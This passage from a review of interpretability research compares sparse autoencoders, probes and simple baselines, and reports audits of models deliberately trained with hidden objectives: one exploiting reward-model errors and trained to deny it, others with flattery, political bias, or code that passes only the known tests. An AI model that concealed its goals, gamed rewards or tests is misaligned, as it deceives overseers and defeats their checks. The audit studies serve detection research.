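The lead over raw activations is only 0.17 percentage points, but the researchers' experiments on artificial data suggest when it might grow. They trained classifiers on some combinations of concepts and tested them on others. If concept A always appears with B in training, a probe for A can partly rely on B, and it fails when A appears with C. With up to 500 concepts, sparse coding was about 92% accurate on the new combinations, compared with about 83% for a linear probe. With many more concepts, sparse coding did worse than the probe because it no longer learned the right directions.

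When given the true directions, the search stayed near 97% at every size, but with the directions an SAE had learned, it did hardly better than the SAE's own encoder. The researchers conclude that the main weakness of SAEs is the directions they learn. Nobody has yet tested this on ordinary text, because no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts.

Other new dictionaries have not brought a similar gain. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) introduces one whose features are more consistent across training runs. On the 113 tasks, classifiers using one or five of its features did about as well as those using the best SAEs. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE trained to keep information that later classifiers might need, and reports no improvement over a standard SAE on the same tasks.

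The strongest claim for dictionaries in practical use comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Its *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes classifiers that detect personal information in text handled by the Japanese company Rakuten's AI agents. The training data was synthetic, and Goodfire reports that SAE classifiers carried over to real data much better than other probes. Smith's team had also tested on unfamiliar text and found the reverse, so which method does better may depend on the task or on how the training data differs from the real data.

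Goodfire also reports that the SAE classifiers cost 15 to 500 times less than having a language model judge each text, with similar accuracy. Ordinary probes are at least as cheap to run because they take the activation directly as input, so this saving isn't a reason to choose dictionaries over probes.

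## Searching without a named target: hypothesis generation and a blind audit

The detection tests all began with a concept that was already named. Peng and colleagues recommend dictionaries for finding concepts that nobody has named yet, and two studies from 2025 tried them on that task. In one, researchers looked for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as which headline gets more clicks. In the other, teams had to work out a language model's hidden objective.

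Neither task can start with a probe for the answer, because the researchers don't yet know what to label. They could train a probe to predict clicks, but it would score each headline without explaining the score.

### Which properties of a headline attract clicks

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) introduced a method called HypotheSAEs. It uses an OpenAI model to turn each text into an embedding, a single vector of 1,536 numbers, then trains a TopK autoencoder on these embeddings. About a thousand features are enough because the dictionary only has to cover one kind of text. These features describe the texts, so the results concern headlines or speeches, not the inner workings of a language model.

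The researchers then fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the strengths of the features. A penalty on the size of the weights sets most of them to exactly zero, and the researchers adjust it until the desired number of features remains, usually 20. The autoencoder learned its features from the texts alone, so this is the first step that uses the outcome.

GPT-4o then proposes three labels for each chosen feature, based on ten texts that activate the feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly. The researchers keep the label that best matches the feature's activity on 200 texts, as judged by the smaller GPT-4o-mini. One feature from the headline data got the label "mentions being surprised or shocked".

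Finally, GPT-4o-mini marks which held-out texts fit each label, and a new regression tests whether those marks predict the outcome.

Selecting features before naming them could go wrong if the label fits the feature badly. Movva and colleagues worked out how much predictive power a label can lose. Let *S* be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, for outcomes from 0 to 1. Then

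*S(label) ≥ S(feature) − (1 − m)/q*

Here *m* is the lower of two shares: how often the concept is present when the feature is active, and how often the feature is active when the concept is present. *q* is the smaller of the share of texts without the concept and the share on which the feature is inactive. Suppose a feature is active on 10% of texts, and 68% of those have a good outcome, compared with 48% of the others. The feature's *S* is then 0.20. If both shares in *m* are 90%, the label's *S* can be at most 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 lower, so it is at least 0.09. If both are 70%, the label's *S* can be up to 0.33 lower, so the formula no longer guarantees that it is above zero.

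### Results on headlines, reviews and speeches

The headlines came from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed each reader one of two headlines for the same article. The other datasets were Yelp restaurant reviews with their star ratings, and US Congress speeches from 2005 to 2007 with each speaker's party.

The team compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome, then has a language model label the network's units. HypoGeniC shows a language model some labeled examples, asks it for hypotheses, then asks for new ones based on the examples the first ones got wrong. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table shows how many were statistically significant on held-out texts when tested together, so near-duplicates counted against a method.

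| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 | Cost for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

To limit costs, the researchers gave NLParam and HypoGeniC at most 20,000 training examples, while HypotheSAEs used 114,000 speeches and 200,000 reviews. The extra data can't explain all of HypotheSAEs' advantage, because its lead was largest on the headlines, where every method had the same 8,800 training pairs.

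Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock won 16 percentage points more often than those that didn't. Headlines with a question for the reader won 12 points less often. Because Upworthy assigned headlines at random, we can be fairly sure that the headlines caused the difference in clicks. But two headlines for an article usually differ in several ways, so the data don't show that surprise was the cause. An editor could test this by writing pairs that differ only in whether they mention surprise.

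HypotheSAEs also predicted the outcome best on headlines and speeches. On reviews, HypoGeniC did slightly better, explaining 78% of the variance in ratings compared with 76% for HypotheSAEs. But HypoGeniC's most predictive hypotheses included "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which almost restates the rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

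The team also tested the method on datasets where the right answers were known. They marked a text as positive if it belonged to any of several topics that people had assigned to Wikipedia articles and congressional bills, then checked whether each method recovered those topics. HypotheSAEs had the best score on eight of nine measures. Some of its answers were slightly off; for example, it narrowed a topic about roads in the northeastern United States to roads in New York.

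Finding something new is harder than finding something predictive. To test whether their hypotheses about the speeches were new, Movva and colleagues compared them with an earlier study's list of 300 phrases typical of one party or the other. Of the 100 hypotheses they generated, 33 were significant, and 28 of those still predicted the speaker's party after they controlled for the phrases. The hypotheses were also easier to interpret than the phrases. The earlier study found that Democrats say "oil companies" more often, while HypotheSAEs found that Democrats criticize oil companies.

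*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method by changing the selection step to account for other variables the researcher names. This could help if, for example, speeches from one party came mostly from certain states and the regression kept choosing features about those states. Peng and colleagues describe another use, in which researchers applied SAEs to human ratings of chatbot answers and found that raters often preferred toxic answers.

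### Searching among millions of features

HypotheSAEs uses an outcome recorded for every text to pick out the relevant features. Someone studying a language model often has no such outcomes, and the dictionary may have millions of features. Templeton and colleagues describe several ways to search such a dictionary.

The researchers mostly started with a single prompt and looked at the features most active on one of its words. The features most active on "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" included one for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, and one for famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

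The most active features are often about punctuation, grammar or particular words. To filter these out, the researchers kept only features that were active on every prompt about a topic and inactive on prompts about other things. Claude wrote some of the prompt sets, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. The same filter worked on images. Some features were active on nearly any picture, so for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, the researchers removed features that were also active on a photo of Taylor Swift. The Golden Gate Bridge feature then ranked first.

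Another method starts from a feature that is already interesting and looks at others with similar directions.

All of these methods find features related to a topic, but a related feature may have little effect on what the model writes next. Attribution estimates that effect. The researcher picks two possible next tokens and calculates *g*, the direction in which a small change to the activation would most increase the first token's score relative to the second's. The attribution of feature *i* is then

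*fᵢ × (dᵢ · g)*

where *fᵢ* is the feature's strength and *dᵢ* its direction. If a feature has strength 10 but each unit changes the difference in scores by only 0.01, its attribution is 0.1. A feature with strength 2 and an effect of 0.5 per unit has an attribution of 1, so it matters ten times as much despite being less active.

Templeton's team tried this on the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Bryant played in California for the Los Angeles Lakers, so the answer is Sacramento. The team compared the model's score for Sacramento with its score for Albany, the capital of New York. Then they switched off features one at a time to measure each one's actual effect. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. These are the concepts needed to get from the player to the city.

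A search by activity would probably have missed some of these features. The California feature was the 97th most active on the prompt, and the Lakers feature was 70th. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution.

When the prompt asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the features for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. This is good evidence that attribution had found steps toward the particular answer and not just facts about Bryant.

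The researchers call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". With other alternatives to Sacramento, some of the top features were only broadly related to trivia or places. On some other prompts, the top features described only the input or the output, perhaps because the steps in between happened at layers the dictionary didn't cover. Attribution also requires a specific output to explain, so it can't help someone who hasn't noticed anything odd about the model.

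### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), one group of researchers trained a model with a hidden objective. Four teams that knew nothing about the objective then had about three days to look for anything concerning and explain it.

The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, which is trained to score answers the way human raters would. The researchers first trained Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to one document, reward models give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these errors. It began to exploit the other five too, as well as new ones described in a prompt. Its objective was evidently to do whatever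 reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it not to admit to this objective.

Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. The main sample had 4.5 million pieces of text, about 450 of which were the invented documents. To succeed, a team had to explain that the model was exploiting errors in reward models and list more than 90% of those errors. Once a team discovered that the model had information about the errors, the rest was easy, so the table shows how long that discovery took.

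| Team | Access | Discovery | Hours elapsed | Total hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, data, no SAEs | Yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | No | More than 14 | More than 70 |

A single member of team 1 solved the problem by running the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and reading the labels and examples of the features active on the final period. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one about errors in reward models, and its activating examples included the invented documents. The feature ranked much higher on the word "behaviors", so that would have been a better place to look.

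Team 2 began by chatting with the model and found a feature that was active when the model suddenly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a movie. Features with similar directions led them to 44 chat transcripts in which the researchers had accidentally left the model's private notes. They used this clue to get the model to reveal more of its odd habits. When they listed these habits in one prompt, the eighth most active feature was about errors in reward models.

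Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's answer as if the model were making private notes about what it should not mention, then let it continue. Among hundreds of continuations, they noticed references to reward models and to an Oxford study, which the invented documents cite. They were about to search the training data for these terms when a search for an invented person's name turned up a document. Marks and colleagues think this route was a lucky accident of the setup, but that it made little difference.

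### What the features contributed to the audit

The fastest team used SAEs, but the times are weak evidence of how useful SAEs are. Teams 1 and 2 were originally one team, which the organizers split after a researcher in New York found the answer before most of the others, in California, were awake. Both resulting teams used SAEs, and one was faster than the team that succeeded without them while the other was slower. Team 4's failure is also weak evidence about SAEs, because that team also lacked the training data.

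After the game, the researchers checked whether team 1 could have done the same with a simple search of the data. They used a small embedding model to find the documents closest in meaning to team 1's sentence, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. This search doesn't use the audited model, so it can't reveal anything hidden in the model. Team 1's feature may have worked similarly, by matching a sentence about AI behavior with documents about AI behavior.

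SAEs did better when the researchers started from examples of the odd behavior. In one example, the model is asked what wedding rings are made of and mentions that gold has atomic number 79, because the documents say that reward models score such details highly. A search for similar documents usually fails here, since an answer about jewelry has little in common with a report on AI research. But a feature about errors in reward models was the 18th most active of a million on that answer.

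The researchers looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn in 100 ordinary chats and found 83 features that were active there more than 90% of the time. Two of them were about errors in reward models. Someone who had noticed nothing strange could have found those two by reading through all 83, which would have taken an afternoon.

These are the best signs in the study that SAEs can reveal something the other methods miss. But by then the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they thought to check the marker only after seeing one of these features active on it. They also tried changing features to find those responsible for an odd part of an answer, such as the chocolate in a lasagna recipe. This worked only with unusually large changes, and some of the features had the opposite of the expected effect.

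Questioning the model also helped. When the researchers used one of team 3's openings, 11% of the continuations mentioned reward models or training on human ratings, and 16% described particular habits the model had learned. This happened even though they had trained the model to resist such tricks. Marks and colleagues warn that the trick may stop working if models get better at withholding this kind of information. They conclude that interpretability can in principle help with audits, but that it would take more blind tests to show that it does in practice.

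### Repeating the audit with an AI agent

Blind tests with people are hard to repeat, because anyone who learns the answer can't take part again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests. In each investigation, the agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses each time.

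With chat alone, the agent identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another language model write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, did better and beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviors.

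SAEs did help with one behavior, a bias against AI regulation. On one version of the model with this bias, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs, whose features pointed it toward AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two tools that used only prompts.

Part of the problem was that the agent did not always use the clues well. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code.

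The dictionary was also at a disadvantage. In Marks's audit, the SAEs learned from data that included the invented documents, so they could form features for reward-model errors. Sheshadri's team used a public dictionary that Goodfire released in January 2025, before these models existed. It could reveal a hidden behavior only through features it had already learned from ordinary text. The result is therefore better evidence about using a ready-made dictionary than about training one for the audit, which takes more compute.

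### Asking a language model to find the differences

Another open-ended task is finding how two language models differ. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran Llama 3.3 70B on texts and used its 65,536 SAE features as tags. To compare two models, one can tag each model's answers and look for features that are more common in one set. Their summary, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, reports that Grok 4 was more careful than other leading models of the time to state its assumptions.

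A simpler approach is to show a language model both sets of answers and ask how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with the SAE-based method. An improved version of the simpler approach did about as well and usually found more abstract differences.

This makes the main results less certain than they look. HypotheSAEs beat methods that relied on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which were modest models by 2026, and a stronger model that can read thousands of headlines at once might propose better hypotheses. SAEs can still tag every text in a large collection with little compute, whereas NLParam and HypoGeniC need a language model to check each text against each hypothesis.

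### Describing activations in words

Even a perfect dictionary needs labels for its features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in English and a second to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the reconstruction error, as in an SAE. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the English description takes the place of the learned dictionary.

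Descriptions can lower the reconstruction error without being true, or even readable. To keep them readable, the researchers first trained both models on summaries of the text that produced each activation, and then penalized large departures from that starting point. The finished systems captured 60% to 80% of the variance.

The descriptions helped the researchers find a fault that nobody had named in advance. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

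The team also returned to the model from Marks's audit. AI agents that could read these descriptions found its hidden objective more often than agents with other tools. They sometimes succeeded without access to the training data, whereas every successful team in the original audit had found the invented documents. This would be a considerable advantage over the way those teams used SAEs if a company wanted an outside audit without sharing its data.

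The descriptions' main weakness is that they can contain false details. If a text mentions a royal dynasty, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in the text. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighboring tokens. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that false claims don't become less common with training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made them less common by other means, but found that long training made the descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks, so here too lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a more useful tool.

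SAE labels can also be wrong, but a feature applies the same calculation to every text. A researcher can measure it on 100,000 speeches and use the results in a regression, as Movva's team did. With free descriptions, someone would first have to decide which of the 100,000 descriptions mention the same thing.

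## Probes and dictionaries compared with simple baselines

Most of the evidence for probes and dictionaries consists of scores, such as a probe's accuracy or the share of variance a dictionary reconstructs. A high score is weak evidence if a much simpler method would do nearly as well. For instance, the linear probes for black and white in Othello-GPT did hardly better than someone who recognizes the empty squares and guesses the rest. Two papers from 2026 make such comparisons more systematically, one for probes and one for sparse autoencoders.

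### Earlier doubts about probe scores

Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried that a flexible probe might learn a task by itself. They built control tasks by giving every word an arbitrary label. For example, "cat" might always belong to category 17. A language model can't have learned these labels in training, so a probe can only predict them by memorizing each word's label. They recommend probes that do well on the real property and badly on the control.

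A probe can find information in the activations that the model may not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these models still recovered the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a probe on a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors. With random initial vectors instead, probe accuracy on the same kind of model, trained on the full dataset, fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, where guessing gives 50%.

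Elazar and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether models use a property. They removed it from the activations until a linear probe could no longer find it, then measured how much worse the model's predictions became. The probe's accuracy before the removal was a poor predictor of this drop. Deleting the dimensions of Claude's counting curve was the same kind of test.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

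In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the best score that one can get from a few simple inputs, which the researcher names beforehand. The ceiling is the best possible score from everything the model received. The model computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain more information about the target than the input does. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

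*U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

A probe can score below the floor, making *U* negative, if the model has discarded some of the simple information or the probe can't extract it.

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies of the same effect. Each study has an estimate and a known sampling error. The right weight for a study depends on its sampling error and on how much the true effect varies between studies, which the model has to infer from the estimates. The probe predicted the logarithm of the total weight. The floor used only the sampling errors, and the ceiling used the estimates as well.

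| Test data | Floor | Probe (R²) | Ceiling | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.63 / 0.81 = 78% |
| Noisier studies | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.31 / 0.38 = 82% |

The probe's scores are much lower when the studies are noisy, but noisy studies also contain less information about the right weights. The probe recovers about the same share of the available information either way, so the lower scores alone don't show that the model represents the weights much less well.

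We can make a rough estimate of this kind for the character count in line breaking. Suppose tokens have four characters on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Estimating the character count as four times the number of tokens on the line would typically be off by about 11 characters. If the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150, that gives an R² of about 0.94. The maximum is 1, because the tokens determine the count exactly, so Claude 3.5 Haiku's score of 0.985 would close about three-quarters of the gap between 0.94 and 1. That is still good evidence that the model takes the lengths of individual tokens into account, but the number of tokens alone would account for most of the 0.985.

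### Four published claims

Garg then computed floors for four well-known probing results. The ceiling for Othello is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Nobody can calculate the ceilings for the other three. For example, predicting where a city is takes knowledge that isn't in its name. Garg set these ceilings to 1, which can only make a positive share too low. The floors may be too low, because a better simple method might exist, and that would make the shares too high.

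| Target | Simple inputs | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | Spelling of the name | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Coordinates of US places | Spelling of the name | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Coordinates of New York City places | Spelling of the name | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Othello: black, white, empty | Disc placement without flips | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
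| Othello: mine, yours, empty | Disc placement without flips | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | Wording | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| User's gender | Wording | 0.92 | 0.94 | 27% |
| User's education | Wording | 0.97 | 0.96 | −24% |

The geography results come from Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who reported that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of named places. Garg's floor used only short sequences of letters from the names. Spelling contains a good deal of information about location, partly because some names include a state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Even so, the probes on the largest model recover about three-quarters of the remaining range for the world and the United States. For New York City, where many names contain a borough or a number, the probe does no better than spelling. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might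 form a map of the city, because the largest did best there, but Garg points out that a larger model might just make better use of the wording.

For Othello, the strictest floor uses which player placed the disc on each square, and when, but ignores every flip. The linear probe for black and white falls below it, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe because the floor came from a nonlinear method. When Garg used linear methods for both, the share rose from −30% to −7%. A fairer test is to add the model's activations to the simple inputs and see whether a linear prediction improves. Accuracy did not improve for black and white, but it rose by 18 percentage points for "mine" and "yours". So only the linear probe with the new labels showed that the model keeps track of flips.

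Garg also reports that a nonlinear probe for black and white recovers only 45% of the headroom. That understates the original result from Li and colleagues, because Garg trained the probes on far fewer positions and reached 89% accuracy. Li and colleagues reported 98.3%, which would recover about 90% of the headroom.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) claimed that language models represent whether a statement is true along one direction. On most of their datasets, a statement's wording predicts its truth no better than chance, but on number comparisons it does so with 97% to 99% accuracy. High accuracy from a probe trained and tested on number comparisons is therefore weak evidence for the claim. Transfer to a different subject is better evidence. Probes trained on number comparisons classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with 97% accuracy, while a classifier trained on the wording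 of the comparisons was at chance on the translations.

Transfer did not always work, however. "Sixty is larger than fifty" is true and "Sixty is smaller than fifty" is false, so a classifier that learns from "larger than" sentences that a large first number means "true" will be wrong about "smaller than" sentences. The wording classifier got all of them wrong. The published probe got only 7% right on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, so it had apparently learned something much like the wording cue. It got 55% right on the 70-billion-parameter model.

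The last claim concerns probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained them on conversations in which language models played users with a given attribute. A classifier that saw only the wording did about as well as the probes on all four attributes. With so little headroom, a difference of one or two percentage points produces a large positive or negative share, so the raw scores are a better guide here. The models playing users had, in effect, been told to reveal the attribute, so these conversations can't show whether Llama-2-Chat maintains a representation of its user. Testing that would require conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

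A simple baseline limits how much a probe's score can prove without an experiment that changes the model's activations. It can't show whether the model uses what the probe finds.

### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on dictionaries. They trained sparse autoencoders with some parts kept random or nearly random, and compared them with fully trained ones. If the standard measures reward meaningful features, the random parts should lower the scores considerably.

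In the frozen-decoder version, each feature has a fixed random direction, and training adjusts the encoder. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder directions are random and fixed, so chance largely determines which texts activate a feature, while training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen version, training can move each decoder direction, but only within about 37 degrees of its random starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

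Besides the variance explained, the researchers measured how well a single feature could tell two classes of text apart, such as positive and negative reviews. They also tried to edit facts. If they transfer the right features from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. These are the results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active features:

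| Version | Variance explained | One-feature accuracy | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In another test, GPT-4o-mini labeled features and then used the labels to predict which texts activate them. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 87% for the best baseline. Some labels for partly random features sounded quite specific, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

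Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but they use the best baseline for each measure. No single baseline in the table matches the trained SAE on every measure. In 30 comparisons across two models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30, and did significantly better on one-feature accuracy in 21 and on fact editing in 20. The gaps are still too small for these scores to be good evidence that the features are real.

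The baselines are also less random than they sound. One-feature accuracy depends only on the features' strengths, which the encoder computes, and the frozen-decoder baseline has a trained encoder. The frozen-encoder baseline is therefore more relevant, and it scores 0.64. The trained SAE closes 23% of the gap between that score and a perfect 1.

The soft-frozen version also has a lot of freedom. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can therefore tilt each feature a long way toward something meaningful. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, reduced the variance explained to 0.69 and the fact-editing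 score to 0.68.

### Recovering known features

The same researchers tested fully trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When some properties were much more common than others, each of the four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them for the most common properties. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance while missing most of the true directions.

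This test is harsher than it looks because it fits many properties into only 100 dimensions. If every active property has strength 1, interference alone makes about 40 inactive properties look at least that strong, twice the number of active ones. By the same calculation, a Gemma-2-2B dictionary with 73,728 features, 160 of them active, would have only about five such false positives. TopK's advantage also disappeared on real activations, where its partly random versions again did nearly as well as the trained one.

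### Dictionaries trained on random models

Another baseline randomizes the language model instead of the dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, labels predicted the features' activity about as well as they did for trained models. But when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, label scores fell close to chance.

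A random transformer turns different tokens into different activations even though it doesn't understand text. A dictionary can therefore learn a feature for "cat", which is easy to label accurately. The researchers did find a difference in how many distinct tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they mostly still responded to one or a few.

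Label scores mostly measure whether a feature is easy to describe, so a feature that responds to a single word tends to score well. Trained and random models differ much more on measures that require the model to have computed something, such as the board reconstruction scores for Othello-GPT.

### Whether the benchmarks are precise enough

The small gaps in the frozen-dictionary study may partly reflect noisy tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeatedly scored the same Gemma-2-2B SAE with different random seeds. For one-feature accuracy on the usual five datasets, two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, and the gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller than that. A version with the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues' study can detect a difference of 0.004, so it would be a better test of the random baselines.

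Chanin recommends dropping two other standard measures. Targeted Probe Perturbation often gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained. Spurious Correlation Removal ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the known features of artificial data, below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

On some tasks, a random dictionary isn't enough. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match items in knowledge graphs and libraries of formal mathematics, giving rare features more weight. To check whether sparsity and this weighting explained the results, the researchers replaced the encoder with a random one that also had 131,072 features. They conclude that the learned features were necessary. The random encoder's average number of active features was close to the SAE's, but it was at some disadvantage because 11% of its features were never active on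 a sample of data.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That seems right. If a random dictionary scores nearly as well as a trained one, the score can't show that the trained dictionary is good, but the trained dictionary may still be good.

### What a dictionary's design rules out

A dictionary can also miss a concept because its encoder is the wrong kind of function. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out what different designs assume about the activations. A ReLU feature is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can single out a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. The same is true of JumpReLU, a variant that learns how strong each feature must be before it counts as active.

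TopK features compete with each other, so their boundaries are more flexible and depend mainly on angles. But TopK uses the same number of features for every activation, even though some concepts need many more dimensions than others.

To test this, the researchers made clusters of points in two dimensions, each standing for a concept. ReLU and JumpReLU features identified an outlying cluster with a perfect F1 score of 1. For a cluster closer to the origin, their score never exceeded 0.5, because any line with that cluster on one side also had points from other clusters on the same side. In a second test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

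The curve helps explain why dictionaries found features for ranges of character counts. If Claude represented the count along a straight line, no ReLU feature could be active only from 40 to 50, because a threshold on a line includes everything beyond it. On a curve, the threshold is a flat boundary that can cut off a single stretch, as a straight line cuts an arc from a circle.

Hindupur's team designed an alternative, SpaDE, which compares each activation with a set of learned points and activates the features for nearby ones. It identified both kinds of cluster perfectly. It also found perfect features for the parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, where ReLU and JumpReLU did worse. But the team studied only concepts that exclude one another, such as noun and verb. A sentence can be about baseball, sarcastic and in the past tense at once, so it is unclear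 how well SpaDE would do on ordinary text. The team doesn't claim that SpaDE is the best design in general, and warns that it can split concepts too finely.

Trying several designs is therefore a sensible precaution when a dictionary seems to lack a concept, as it was for the Othello board.

### Evidence that carries more weight

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and ranked the kinds of evidence they offer. Selected examples that activate a feature are weak evidence for its label. Correct predictions on unseen texts are stronger evidence, and near misses and counterexamples that separate the feature from similar ones are stronger still. The labels in the frozen-dictionary study passed only the test of prediction on unseen texts, with random texts as the comparison.

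Rewrapping prose at many widths is a stronger test, but a random dictionary would still be a useful comparison. A random direction can capture part of a curve that runs through six dimensions, so the most sensitive of many thousands of random features might also have bumps in their tuning curves.

Changing the activations tests whether a feature matters to the model, but the fact-editing results show that this test can also be too easy to pass. The editing method trains a mask to choose which features to transfer, so it searches thousands of features for a combination that works. Success is less likely to be luck when the researcher's explanation already implies what a particular change should do, as it did when Lindsey's team swapped one addition feature for another in a citation. The addition and line-breaking studies both used transcoders or crosscoders, which Korznikov and colleagues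 did not test.

An intervention also needs to leave the rest of the activation alone. If a researcher replaces an activation with an edited reconstruction, the model also loses everything the dictionary failed to reconstruct, and that loss could cause the effect. To avoid this, one can add only the change in the feature to the original activation:

*a′ = a + (f′ᵢ − fᵢ) dᵢ*

Comparing directions cannot replace such tests, because a feature's decoder can have the right direction while its encoder fails to respond to the corresponding property. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, examined features whose directions matched known ones with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, 9% of these features were never active when the property was present. In a degraded SAE, up to 77% were never active.

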